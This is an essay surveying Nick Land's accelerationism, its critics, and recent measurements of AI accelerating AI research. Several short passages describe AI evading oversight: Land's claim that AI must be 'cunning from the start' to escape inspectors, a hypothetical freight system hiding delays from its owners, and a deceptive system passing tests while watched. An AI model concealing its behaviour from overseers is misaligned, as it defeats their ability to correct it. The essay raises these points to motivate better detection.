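Land gave a modern version in "Machinic Desire", where he described a rich investor striving to double ten billion dollars and asked what could be more impersonal. Greed for goods hardly explains this striving, because the investor could not spend what he already has. In the 2017 text, Land wrote that the whole process "grows in order to grow". A critic writing for the Diffractions Collective compared this to a bizarre Sermon on the Mount in which the means of production become the ends.

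This is the sense of purpose that comes from selection, one of the three in the first section. Firms that reinvest outgrow firms whose owners spend the profits, so the surviving firms look as if they wanted growth for its own sake. This requires no planner, which makes it one of the better-supported parts of Land's theory. But selection doesn't provide foresight, so Land needed another argument to show that capital plans ahead. He later tried to give one in his posts on the goals of intelligence.

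If the system's only end is its own growth, something has to measure that growth, and Land said that prices do. Non.copyriot's *Nick Land's Teleoplexia and Capital*, a critical commentary on the essay, says that the growth appears in economic terms as productivity, competitiveness and the value of capital assets. It then lists three complications, which Land called commercial relativism, historical virtuality and systemic reflexivity. To illustrate these, suppose that the market value of a software company doubles in a year.

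- The value is a price, and prices only compare things with one another. Perhaps the company has become better at what it does, or perhaps money has lost half its value.
- Most of the value is a guess about future profits. If the guess is wrong, the doubling was a bubble.
- The rise changes the facts it is supposed to measure. The company can now borrow more cheaply, hire better engineers and buy its rivals.

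Prices also don't measure what people do without pay. When families cook less and eat out more, measured output rises even if they eat the same meals. So it is hard to tell real acceleration, in which the system can do more, from apparent acceleration, in which only measured output rises.

Land answered that markets would have to improve their own measurements. He imagined a price system that favoured whatever speeded up its own automation, until pricing became a kind of machine thinking. This makes the problem worse, because nobody outside the market can check a measure that is part of the process it measures, and a believer can count every boom as progress and every crash as a correction. The Diffractions critic similarly complains that the direction of the process can be measured only by taking part in it. Land's account also leaves out evidence, cited by Non.copyriot, that profit rates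 tend to fall and debts grow while computers make finance faster. If trading speeds up and production does not, much of the acceleration is illusory. One way out is to use measures other than prices, such as the energy a calculation takes or the tasks an AI system can complete.

### Safety institutions as the damping part of the loop

In his 1990s essays, Land used the term *Human Security System* for everything that holds the process back, including states, families, schools and even a person's sense of being a separate self. He also wrote of "Turing cops", who resemble the police in William Gibson's novels who stop AI systems from becoming too powerful. Today's equivalents would include licensing laws, the safety teams inside AI companies and government institutes that test AI models.

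On this account, such institutions are part of the process and provide its negative feedback, as a thermostat does for a room. Land later borrowed the engineers' term "hunting" for the way a slow thermostat overshoots in one direction and then the other. This suggests that AI regulators would act too late, then too harshly, and then concede too much.

In the 2017 introduction, Land also argued that each technological advance leaves less time to decide about the next, although people assume they will always have as long to think as they have now. He compared this to a hydrogen bomb, in which one explosion crushes the fuel for another. In his account, a society's ability to make decisions collapses as technology grows explosively. By the time people agree that they must act, he wrote, "doing anything, at this point, would take too long".

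The comparison with feedback does not support so strong a conclusion. Negative loops can overcome positive ones, as deposit insurance shows, and the outcome depends on the strength and speed of each. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices fall far enough, and they can do so quickly because people agreed on the rule beforehand. So if the time to decide is shrinking, that is at least as good a reason to decide early as to give up.

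Land's argument needs the strong reading of autonomy, but his historical evidence also supports at most the weak one. In "Meltdown" he listed powers that he said world commerce had overcome, including Napoleon's Continental System, the Third Reich and the Soviet International. But the Third Reich lost to the armies of other states, including the Soviet Union, which ran their war economies largely by government order. That particular governments failed to hold back their rivals does not show that markets defeat governments.

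One remark in "Meltdown" is more useful to people who work on safety. Land wrote that AI "has to be cunning from the start" because the police will already be waiting when it appears. This point does not depend on the rest of his theory. If inspectors remove every system that looks dangerous, the remaining systems are either safe or good at looking safe. This worry concerns individual AI systems, so it belongs to the agent view. It is a reason to design tests that can detect concealment.

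Land did not regret the loss of control. He described mankind as the "temporary host" of the process, never its master, and compared human brains to medieval villages, too cramped for thinking that would be better done elsewhere. If what matters is that thinking continues, it need not matter whether humans do it. But Land asserted this standard more than he defended it, and people might well object to being replaced.

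### Lê's interpretation

Vincent Lê, a philosopher who published *Unknown Lands*, a book on Land, in 2025, thinks that most people who now use the word accelerationism have misunderstood Land. In an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Lê distinguishes Land's early theory from the views of accelerationist terrorists, who hope for a white racial state, and of effective accelerationists, who expect technology to make people rich and healthy. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who has written that the techno-capital machine "works for us". Both groups expect some people to benefit in the end, but on Lê's reading, Land's theory doesn't predict that anyone will.

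Lê attributes Land's changes of side to a single motive, to attack the human habit of seeing the universe as though it revolved around us. Around 1988, Land hoped that a revolution against capitalism would do this. By 1993, he had decided that capitalism would do it better, because a superintelligent machine would show how limited human intelligence is. Tuomas instead finds continuity in Land's subject, arguing that Land wrote about capital from 1988 to his 2018 book on Bitcoin and changed only his attitude to it.

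Lê's version fits the early work well, because it explains why Land could call for a militant feminist revolt in his 1988 essay and for freer markets in his 1993 essay. Tuomas's version fits the later work better. In 2017 Land defined accelerationism as "simply the self-awareness of capitalism", which would be odd if he saw capitalism only as a tool for humbling people. Lê's version also leaves a gap in the argument. Human vanity may be a good target for philosophers, but attacking it does not require human extinction. Copernicus moved humanity from the centre of the universe without hurting anyone, and a machine far cleverer than people would expose the limits of human thought even if it did everything they asked.

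### Whether the theory requires Land's politics

Land left Warwick in 1998 and later moved to Shanghai. Over the following decades, he and the American blogger Curtis Yarvin became leading writers of the neoreactionary right, and Land attacked democracy and equality. In *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona describes the two men's contempt for what they called the Cathedral, a network of universities, media, charities and officials. Land accused it of obstructing "acceleration into techno-commercial Singularity".

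That phrase connects the politics to the theory. If progressive institutions are the brake, anyone who wants the process to go faster has a reason to want those institutions gone. But the theory gives no grounds for thinking that anyone ought to want more of the process, and it implies that the brakes will fail whether or not anyone attacks them. It also gives no grounds for thinking that democracies slow the process more than dictatorships do, since a dictator can close a laboratory overnight.

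Land's early essays identified different restraints on capitalism. "Machinic Desire" listed tribe, custom and authority among the relics that markets were sweeping away, and "Meltdown" blamed philosophy's taste for despotism for "top-down solutions that always screw up viciously". According to the editors of *Fanged Noumena*, his first essays treated racism, nationalism and patriarchy as the main restraints on the forces that capitalism had released. A reader could start from these essays and reach politics nearly opposite to Land's, as Rios (2025) does in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!*, which draws a queer future from them. Land has said that his early texts belong to "another life".

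## Accelerationists who reject Land's account of the process

Several of Land's best critics were his readers and colleagues. Some of them spoke at a symposium on accelerationism in London in September 2010, and k-punk's *Accelerationism full blurb* (2010) lists their connections. The philosopher Ray Brassier had co-edited *Fanged Noumena*, and the critic Mark Fisher, who wrote the k-punk blog, was a founding member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who later wrote the left accelerationists' manifesto, also spoke. Like Land, these critics regarded capitalism as an impersonal process that no individual controls, but they denied that this settles what people can do about it.

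### Brassier on a theory with nobody to hold it

Brassier asked whether Land's programme makes sense on its own terms. The programme begins from Kant's claim that people never know things apart from the way the human mind presents them. Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* (2021), a set of notes on the talk, gives the example of a carpenter, who can know how a table looks, feels and is made, but still knows it only as it appears to people. Land held instead that what people cannot know is the process that produces their own ideas, and he identified that process with capitalism. Brassier objected that people's pictures of the world then become illusions that misrepresent the process underneath.

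Anyone who accepts Land's theory that capitalism produces people's ideas without regard to truth has no reason to believe it, since the theory is one of those ideas. In his essay for e-flux, Williams summarised Brassier's related objection that if thinking is only one more process in the world, nothing in the theory explains what makes a valid argument better than an invalid one. Williams concluded that Land's theory cannot justify itself, except perhaps through the force of its style.

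Land could reply that a belief can be accurate even if its cause is blind, just as a thermometer usually gives the right temperature although it responds to heat and not to arguments. But people trust thermometers because they have checked them. Markets provide a check on some beliefs, since a trader who is wrong about the coffee harvest loses money. They provide a much weaker check on a theory of where history is going, and they also reward errors that sell. The reply may therefore justify trusting the trader's beliefs, but it gives little reason to trust Land's theory.

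Brassier's other objection is to Land's invitation to side with a process that would abolish his readers as agents. Brassier asked, "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?" Doing so is not always contradictory. A patient who asks for a general anaesthetic chooses to be unable to will anything for a few hours, but she has a purpose, such as a repaired knee, and expects to wake up and benefit from it. If nobody with purposes survives the process Land describes, there will be nobody for whom it could count as a success.

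Land can answer that he was describing the process, not recommending it. His 2017 definition of accelerationism as capitalism's self-awareness suggests this. That answer avoids the problem, but it is inconsistent with his political writing, in which he urges people to remove obstacles to the process.

Lê (2018), in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science*, says Brassier also objected that Land wanted philosophers to stop seeing reality in human terms, yet chose a human institution, capitalism, to represent inhuman reality. Brassier preferred to represent it with the eventual death of the solar system, which no politics can affect. On Lê's reading, Land would answer that capitalism is not really human because it tends towards human extinction. But wars also destroy people, and they are human institutions.

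Brassier's objections give people grounds to stop relying on Land's account of the process and to look for other evidence. They do not show that the process is harmless, since it could be dangerous even if Land gives no good reason to think so.

### Fisher on a capitalism that slows down

In *Terminator vs Avatar*, an essay in Urbanomic's anthology *#Accelerate*, Fisher argued that Land had dropped the half of Deleuze and Guattari's theory in which capitalism rebuilds the ties it has loosened. Lê makes the same point, noting that capitalism in *Anti-Oedipus* still depends on families and states.

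AI models, the most advanced product of the process, still depend on property law. As record companies did with songs, AI companies now control access to their models: they keep the parameters secret, charge for use, and rely on contracts and courts to prevent copying.

Fisher also thought that capitalism often slows invention. In *A social and psychic revolution of almost inconceivable magnitude* (2013), he wrote that "we live in a moment of profound cultural deceleration". His evidence was that even the most contemporary radio station played only music that listeners could have heard in the 1990s. Williams likewise wrote in 2013 that the source of the novelties Land promised "has run dry", leaving people with slightly better consumer gadgets.

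Land could reply that pop music is a poor measure of industry, since computers improved enormously while the songs stayed the same. The complaint about gadgets is also less convincing now that private companies have built AI systems that write working software. Fisher is right that capitalism keeps rebuilding limits, but these have not stopped rapid progress in the technology Land cared about most.

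Even the first claim may not hold for ever. Land could say that capital needs families, customers and courts only until machines can replace them. In Critch's stories, companies trade mainly with one another and no longer need human customers. But they would still need something to enforce their contracts, and whoever provided it would have some power over them.

### The manifesto: speed and steering

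Srnicek and Williams drew a different lesson from Fisher's complaint. In *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2013), they accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration. They used "speed" to mean faster movement within fixed rules, and "acceleration" to mean movement that also involves navigation, a search for new directions and new rules.

Finance provides an example of mere speed. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut a few milliseconds from the time a trading message took. Traders paid heavily to use it because being first was profitable. The purpose of the trading stayed the same, and any advantage disappeared once rivals had an equally fast connection.

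The manifesto's main practical claim is that people can repurpose the technology that capitalism has built. Srnicek and Williams compared unused possibilities in existing technology to biological pre-adaptations, features that later serve a new function. Feathers, for instance, probably kept animals warm before they helped them fly. Similarly, a retailer's software for predicting demand and routing lorries might be used to distribute medicines according to need.

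Repurposing would take more than a change of owner, though. The retailer's software learned from purchases, so it has no record of people who needed something and could not afford it. A health service that took over the software would have to collect different data and give the software a different target. It could reuse the warehouses and lorries more easily than the predictions.

Srnicek and Williams did not list everything that collective steering would require, but their proposals imply at least five conditions:

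- People need a usable model of the existing economy. Srnicek and Williams wanted the left to learn network analysis, large-scale data analysis and simulations of many interacting agents.
- They need some agreement about where to go, which the manifesto calls a "speculative image" of a future economy.
- Somebody needs the authority to act on the plan. Srnicek and Williams wanted a central authority under collective control, combined with networks of people who improvise.
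- The project needs money, media and organised support strong enough to overcome opponents.
- The people in charge have to notice their mistakes and change course, since nobody can predict exactly what an intervention will do.

Srnicek and Williams's example was Project Cybersyn, a Chilean attempt in the early 1970s to manage state-owned factories with a computer and a telex network. A military coup ended the project in 1973. In their manifesto, Srnicek and Williams attribute the failure of Cybersyn and similar Soviet experiments to political and technological constraints. Better computers might remove the technological constraints but would not have prevented the coup.

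The condition about authority is also weaker than it looks, because Srnicek and Williams defined democracy by its goal, collective self-mastery, and not by voting or public assemblies. They also allowed some secrecy and exclusion. A government could claim to be increasing society's mastery of itself while ignoring most people, and the manifesto provides no procedure for those people to correct it.

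Land can answer the last condition with his argument that the time left for decisions keeps shrinking. If regulators spend two years testing a rule on one AI model while companies replace that model every few months, the results will apply to a system that hardly anyone still uses. Some rules would still work after the model is replaced, such as rules about who owns a system or who pays for the damage it does. The manifesto is therefore more convincing about steering through ownership and law than about steering through ever better models of the economy.

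### Unconditional accelerationism

A group of bloggers concluded that both left and right had misunderstood acceleration. They called their position *unconditional accelerationism* because they would not make acceleration depend on any political programme. One of them, Vincent Garton, a historian of political thought at Cambridge, called in *Leviathan Rots* (2017) for a theory that went beyond both restoring the state and "its neocameralist multiplication". Neocameralism is Curtis Yarvin's proposal that companies should own countries and run them for profit, so Garton was rejecting a right-wing programme that Land had favoured.

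Edmund Berger gave the group's most detailed argument against planning in *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (Synthetic Zero, 2017). He started from Marx's formula for capital, in which money buys goods that sell for more money, which buys more goods. Berger thought this loop set off other loops in technology, trade and culture, and made society steadily more complex. He argued that planners have to be able to see what they are planning, so planning eventually fails as complexity rises.

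Berger's main evidence came from the British cybernetician Ross Ashby, who built machines called homeostats. When something disturbs a homeostat, it tries new settings until it becomes stable again. Ashby connected four homeostats with 25 settings each, which gave 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations, and they could settle within seconds. A hundred homeostats, all connected to one another, would have 25¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁴⁰, and finding a stable one by chance would take far longer than the age of the universe. Berger inferred that planners could stabilise a complex society only by removing variety from it, which would mean restricting trade, movement and the making of new tools. He thought this also ruled out the flexible or decentralised planning that left accelerationists might prefer.

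The calculation assumes that every machine is connected to every other. If the hundred homeostats formed 25 separate groups of four, each group could settle within seconds. Real economies fall between these two arrangements. A bakery in Lyon rarely has to adjust to a garage in Osaka, though a financial crisis can affect both. Planners also do not search at random. Ashby's result is therefore a good argument against planning everything at once, but a poor one against decentralised planning.

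Berger also predicted that size would become a liability and that activity would move towards smaller firms and individuals. AI has not developed that way so far, since a few very large companies build the most advanced systems. If companies that large can direct AI research, complexity alone does not explain why governments could not influence it.

Garton offered a more philosophical argument, which Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* quotes at length. He thought the question "What is to be done?" already assumes that human action is the measure of the world. He wrote that directed human action is basically unimportant against the scale of capital and of the universe. His own answer to the question was "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go". He called this alternative *antipraxis*, after *praxis*, the Marxist word for political action guided by theory, and it did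 not mean doing nothing.

A woman who wants to spend her life campaigning for AI regulation would be doing what she wills, so Garton's advice gives no grounds for telling her to stop. And even if one person can do little, that doesn't show that millions of people acting together would achieve nothing. Xenogothic reads antipraxis more sympathetically, as action outside institutions such as political parties, which had offered few alternatives after the financial crash of 2008. On that reading, antipraxis is a reasonable response to a particular political failure, but it doesn't show that every attempt to direct the process must fail.

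A commenter replying to Berger on Synthetic Zero raised another of Brassier's points, that tactics are dangerous without a strategy. People who intensify a process without deciding its purpose may find that someone else has decided it. For example, Berger recommended encrypted communication and untaxed markets to escape both states and monopolies. Dissidents can use those tools, but so can companies and criminals with clearer plans.

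### Negarestani on intelligence and reasons

O'Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*, counts both Brassier and the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani among the thinkers Land inspired. Negarestani agreed with Land that the present form of humanity is not sacred. But in "The Labor of the Inhuman" (2014) he used "inhuman" in nearly the opposite sense from Land, to mean people's own capacity to revise what being human involves.

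In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), Negarestani argued that intelligence consists in the practice of giving and answering to reasons, which people learn from one another through language. For example, someone who claims that everyone deserves a fair trial is committed to a fair trial for a man she hates. If a critic points this out, she has to accept the consequence, withdraw the claim, or explain why the man's case is different. On Negarestani's definition, a process that only makes itself bigger or faster is not yet a mind.

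An online shop illustrates the difference. Suppose its software tests two versions of a page and keeps whichever sells more. Two per cent of visitors buy from the old version and 3 per cent from the new one, which has a blue background and a notice saying "only two left", so the software keeps the new one. A customer complains that the warehouse holds two hundred. The software cannot consider whether the complaint is justified, because it registers complaints only if they reduce sales.

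The owners might add reducing complaints to the software's target. The software could then remove the false notice or make the complaint form harder to find, and if both worked equally well, it would have no reason to choose the first. An employee who had approved the notice could admit that it was false, take it down, and check the other pages for the same mistake. She might refuse, but she would understand what the customer was asking for. The software may optimise better than she could, but it cannot justify what it does.

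Negarestani applied this distinction to Land in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (December 2025), a polemic in which he refers to "The Labor of the Inhuman" as his own earlier essay. He objected that Land treats whatever wins as justified by winning. A high price may reflect scarcity, monopoly or coercion, so price is "a signal, not a reason". He also distinguished being selected from being *selected for*. In the shop, the blue background survived along with the notice, but it may have done nothing for sales. Likewise, the survival of capitalist economies does not show which of their features helped them survive, or that intelligence was one of those features.

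The same essay argues against Land's claim that means become ends. Negarestani remarked that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that what he really wants is oxygen. This is a good answer to anyone who infers people's true desires from what they need. It is weaker against Land's point about selection among firms, which doesn't depend on what anybody wants.

In e-flux, Williams also reports a more technical objection from Negarestani. Computers work in separate steps and round off their measurements, while many natural processes are continuous, and in some of these a tiny rounding error grows large. Negarestani inferred that a process built on computation could not produce the runaway future Land imagined. But such a process doesn't seem to need perfect accuracy. Weather forecasts have the same problem and are still useful for several days, and a machine could design better machines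 without predicting nature perfectly.

In the *Triple Ampersand* essay, Negarestani answered an earlier article by Lê, "Spirit in the Crypt", which defended Land. Lê thought that limiting intelligence to beings who exchange reasons was dogmatic humanism. He suggested that superior intelligences might filter out human errors better than discussion could, and that "only time will tell". Negarestani replied that anyone who makes this claim is still offering a reason.

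Both have a point. Experiments often settle disputes that argument cannot, but people must first agree on what result would count against each side. If any outcome counts as the right answer, they learn nothing by waiting to see it.

Land's simpler reply is that the definition hardly matters. If software that doesn't act for reasons can outcompete people who do, those people gain little by refusing to call it a mind. Another essay published by Triple Ampersand, *A Darkness unto Itself*, comes close to admitting this. It keeps the account of rational agency in *Intelligence and Spirit* but drops the book's account of how AI would develop, because current systems can act more effectively without becoming more rational in that sense. Negarestani's theory is therefore more useful for deciding which systems deserve authority than for predicting which will gain power.

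### Redirecting AI, educating it or watching it

Suppose a company owns an AI system that runs most of a country's freight. Srnicek and Williams would want to redirect it. A public owner could tell the system to serve remote villages as well as profitable cities, and could open its plans to inspection. Public ownership deals with competitive pressure, but it assumes the system does what its owner tells it. If the system had learned to hide delays from the company because it was penalised for reported delays, it might hide them from the government too.

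Negarestani would want to educate the freight system. In e-flux, he described artificial general intelligence, a machine with at least the full range of human mental abilities, as part of thought's effort to understand and remake itself. Such a machine would have to learn to give reasons and respond to those of others. Producing explanations would not be enough, because a language model can write a plausible justification that had no influence on what it did. A better test would be to refute the freight system's stated reason for neglecting a village and see whether its later decisions change, both for that village and for others. A deceptive system might still pass while people were watching.

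A system that passed would create a difficulty for the manifesto, because Negarestani holds that anyone who recognises a machine as a rational agent must also stop treating it as a tool. The public owner could no longer repurpose the freight system at will, and would have to persuade it or reach an agreement with it. Until a system passes, he thinks, nobody should give it authority that people cannot question and correct, however capable it is.

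Unconditional accelerationists would mostly watch. They could build small freight networks of their own or find ways to live without the large one, but they would not expect a vote or a plan to change the technology's direction. The company would still choose what the freight system optimises.

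## Whether capital and AI development form a self-reinforcing intelligence

Land's theory contains two testable factual claims, that capital is an intelligence and that AI development already reinforces itself. Each needs its own evidence because either could be true without the other. AI could speed up AI research in an economy that has no goals of its own, and an economy could behave like a mind even if it had no computers.

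### A formal model of capital

Land never spelled out what would have to be true for capital to count as an AI. Carissimo and Korecki (2024) tried to in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, where they define capital as "a historical agential system" made up of quantified value and whatever pursues more of it.

They borrowed their mathematics from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards. At each step, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward. Its behaviour is a rule that takes everything it has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible action. Ten propositions apply this scheme to money. A bakery with 100,000 euros illustrates the main ones:

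- Capital comes in smallest units, such as the cent.
- Each unit gives whoever controls it something to observe and something to do, depending on where it is. The bakery's money can buy an oven but not a copper mine.
- Some actions create new units, which can act in turn. If the oven pays for itself, the profit can go towards a second one.
- An agent controls a block of units and can make them act together. A larger block can do more.
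- The available options change over time, and some disappear for good.
- Every agent of capital tries to enlarge its own block.

Carissimo and Korecki express the last proposition by adding up an agent's future rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and each step is a year, a euro earned in ten years counts for about 35 cents now.

People, companies, nations and AI systems can all be agents in this model. A social media platform's recommendation system, for example, takes in data about users and picks the posts that keep them watching, which brings in advertising money.

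The link between capital and AI depends on how agents make decisions. Some decisions rest on things nobody has quantified, as when a baker closes on Sundays to be with her children. Others come from calculation, which Carissimo and Korecki equate with optimisation. They conclude that capital is artificially intelligent only to the extent that its behaviour comes from calculation. They also deny that capital intends anything. In their view, people can find meaning in a price, as they can in a language model's output, even though nothing intended that meaning.

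Land's influence on Carissimo and Korecki is clearest in their definition of capital as growth that promotes itself. They also quote his remark that money has turned the economy into numbers before any economist studies it. This lets them treat money as the reward in their model without justifying the choice. They do not adopt his view that the outcome is inevitable, so their model supports a much weaker claim than his.

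### Many goals or one

The definition already includes the pursuit of more value, so the model is not evidence that capital pursues anything. The propositions also assign this goal to each agent, not to capital as a whole. If one trader wins a million euros from another, the winner's block grows but the total stays the same. A price war can shrink the capital of every firm in it. Capital as a whole would be certain to have the goal only if one owner controlled everything, the economic version of Bostrom's singleton.

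Capital differs in an important way from the AI systems it is compared with, because nobody adjusts all the firms in an economy to increase total capital. When engineers train a language model, by contrast, they calculate one measure of error for the whole network and adjust all its parameters to reduce it.

Carissimo and Korecki suggest that capital has something like a will of its own, because most people want to protect the environment and avoid war, yet capital keeps growing from pollution and arms sales. But they also say that capital can grow by improving nature and that trade does better in peacetime, so attributing a will to capital doesn't help predict which of these outcomes will occur. Pollution also has a simpler explanation. Drivers would like cleaner air, but each gains almost nothing by giving up their own car.

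Economists already say that markets aggregate information, so calling them intelligent should add some further prediction. One candidate is that prices change what people want. A man who never wanted a second flat may want one after seeing prices double. If so, as Carissimo and Korecki point out, prices don't simply reflect preferences. That is a weakness in the simplest account of markets, but positive feedback explains the effect without any intelligence.

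Another candidate is their measure of capital's *entropy*, which is how unpredictable the combined results of its units' actions are. Suppose two investors each pick one of two shares at random. The four possible results are equally likely, so the entropy is two bits. If one investor always copies the other, only two equally likely results remain and the entropy is one bit. Carissimo and Korecki note that agents lower entropy by making units act together, and that people often treat low entropy as a sign of life. But they did not measure entropy in a real economy, and a panic in which everyone sells would also lower it.

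A better test would be whether parts of capital accept losses to benefit the whole. Suppose a government announces a tax on automation starting in five years. If markets only aggregate information, each firm will prepare for itself. If capital is a single planner, some firms should also accept such losses without a contract, a trade association or any prospect of repayment. Carissimo and Korecki offer no evidence of this behaviour, and the idea that every agent enlarges its own block suggests that it would be rare.

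A more general objection is that a system can optimise without having a single objective, a memory or a plan. Natural selection produced the eye without any of these, so even proof that markets optimise would not show that they are an agent. The best reply is that people also fall short of this standard. Brains consist of cells that plan nothing, and people forget things and have conflicting desires. Accounts and contracts also give capital better records than natural selection has, and large firms plan decades ahead.

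The reply shows that intelligence comes in degrees and can arise from parts that lack it. But a brain's cells depend on one body and die with it, whereas a firm can profit from a rival's ruin. Firms make their own plans, which often conflict. It is reasonable to say that capital contains many planners, but there is little support for saying that capital itself plans. Anyone trying to restrain capital would therefore face many opponents with partly opposed interests, instead of one opponent that had prepared for them.

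Carissimo and Korecki's measure is still useful. They think an economy run entirely by AI is possible, and nearly all decisions in it would come from calculation. Their question then becomes how much of the work AI already does, starting with the work of building AI.

### Loop strength

Whether AI development runs away depends on the strength of its feedback loop, as it did for the bank run. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every 1 per cent improvement in AI helps researchers to make a further improvement of *r* per cent. An initial 1 per cent improvement then leads to a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … per cent, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) per cent when *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.5, as it was in the bank run that stopped at 200 withdrawals, the total is 2 per cent. If *r* is 0.9, the total is 10 per cent, and if *r* is 1 or more, it has no limit.

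When *r* is close to 1, a small increase has a large effect, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total. The formula also leaves out how long each round takes, and *r* can fall as researchers use up the easy improvements.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates this strength for AI research. It defines *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and supply of computing power stay fixed. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last. Economists have found that steady progress takes more and more research in industries from farming to computer chips.

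In the main loop of their model, better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra research improves the algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of its links, so one very weak link makes the whole loop weak. They estimated the links as follows:

- *From research effort to algorithms.* Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so this link is about 1. Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level.
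- *From algorithms to capability.* Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.
- *From capability to research effort.* They found almost no direct evidence for this link.

They therefore calculated how strong the last link would have to be. The loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent, because seven points would then raise effort nearly threefold, which is about enough to triple efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the American company Anthropic, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

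The available figures suggest less than that. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which would put *r* in the illustration a little below 0.6.

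That estimate is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the help they got, and human work is only one part of research. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average would not show. If productivity had doubled over the last five points alone, each of those points would have raised it by about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

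### Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Much of the evidence on whether AI speeds up AI development comes from staff surveys. METR (2026), a nonprofit group in Berkeley that tests AI models, criticised Anthropic for relying on such a survey in its risk report of February 2026. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse questions, and noted that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. Claude writes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to company figures cited in *RSI Is the New AGI*, but more code does not necessarily mean better AI.

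Anthropic has also published a chart of Claude's role in its AI research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam writes that AI models led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the tasks in the chart but completed none entirely by themselves. The share of tasks involving AI does not show how much faster the research went.

Naam also used OpenAI's internal records, which showed that its models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could do with 80 per cent reliability were roughly 15 minutes, whereas benchmark scores suggested about four hours. Naam admits that the tasks differ, but he thinks the gap shows how much harder real research is than tests. He estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and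 colleagues' figures imply a factor of less than two.

Naam's evidence shows that AI cannot yet run a research programme alone. It is less informative about the strength of the loop, because people can be part of it. If an agent saves a researcher a day's work and she spends ten minutes correcting its output, she still gets the result sooner. METR similarly objected in its review that Anthropic's argument left out how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

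An experiment on a small language model shows what agents can do without that help. Volunteers compete to train the model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that METR estimated each further 1 per cent of speed required about 16 hours of human work, or 2,500 dollars. METR then gave six AI models up to 10,000 dollars each to improve an already fast version, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, which may quickly clear the low branches and then add little until someone builds a taller robot.

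The strongest evidence of acceleration so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR analysed internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It compared the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

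METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of it, perhaps 80 per cent, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given for an earlier model a few months before. Their answers came from informal polls and interviews, so they have the weaknesses METR had criticised in May.

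Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its staff disagreed among themselves. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to test. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

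Some sceptics think money explains more of the change. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional piece by Dean Ball of OpenAI, mentions the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR's statement about training compute answers only part of this objection, because companies also use computing power to run experiments and research agents. It is not publicly known how much of the acceleration came from those uses.

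The report weakens one of Naam's arguments, that progress had shown no sign of speeding up. That argument was easier to defend using only public data. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The same post gives an earlier estimate of at least 1.5, from the technical document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5.

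A doubling still does not show that the loop sustains itself. In the illustration, if *r* rose from 0 to 0.5 and stayed there, the pace of progress would double and then level off. If *r* is still rising, the pace will keep increasing, and only later measurements can distinguish the two cases. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

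### The financial half of the loop

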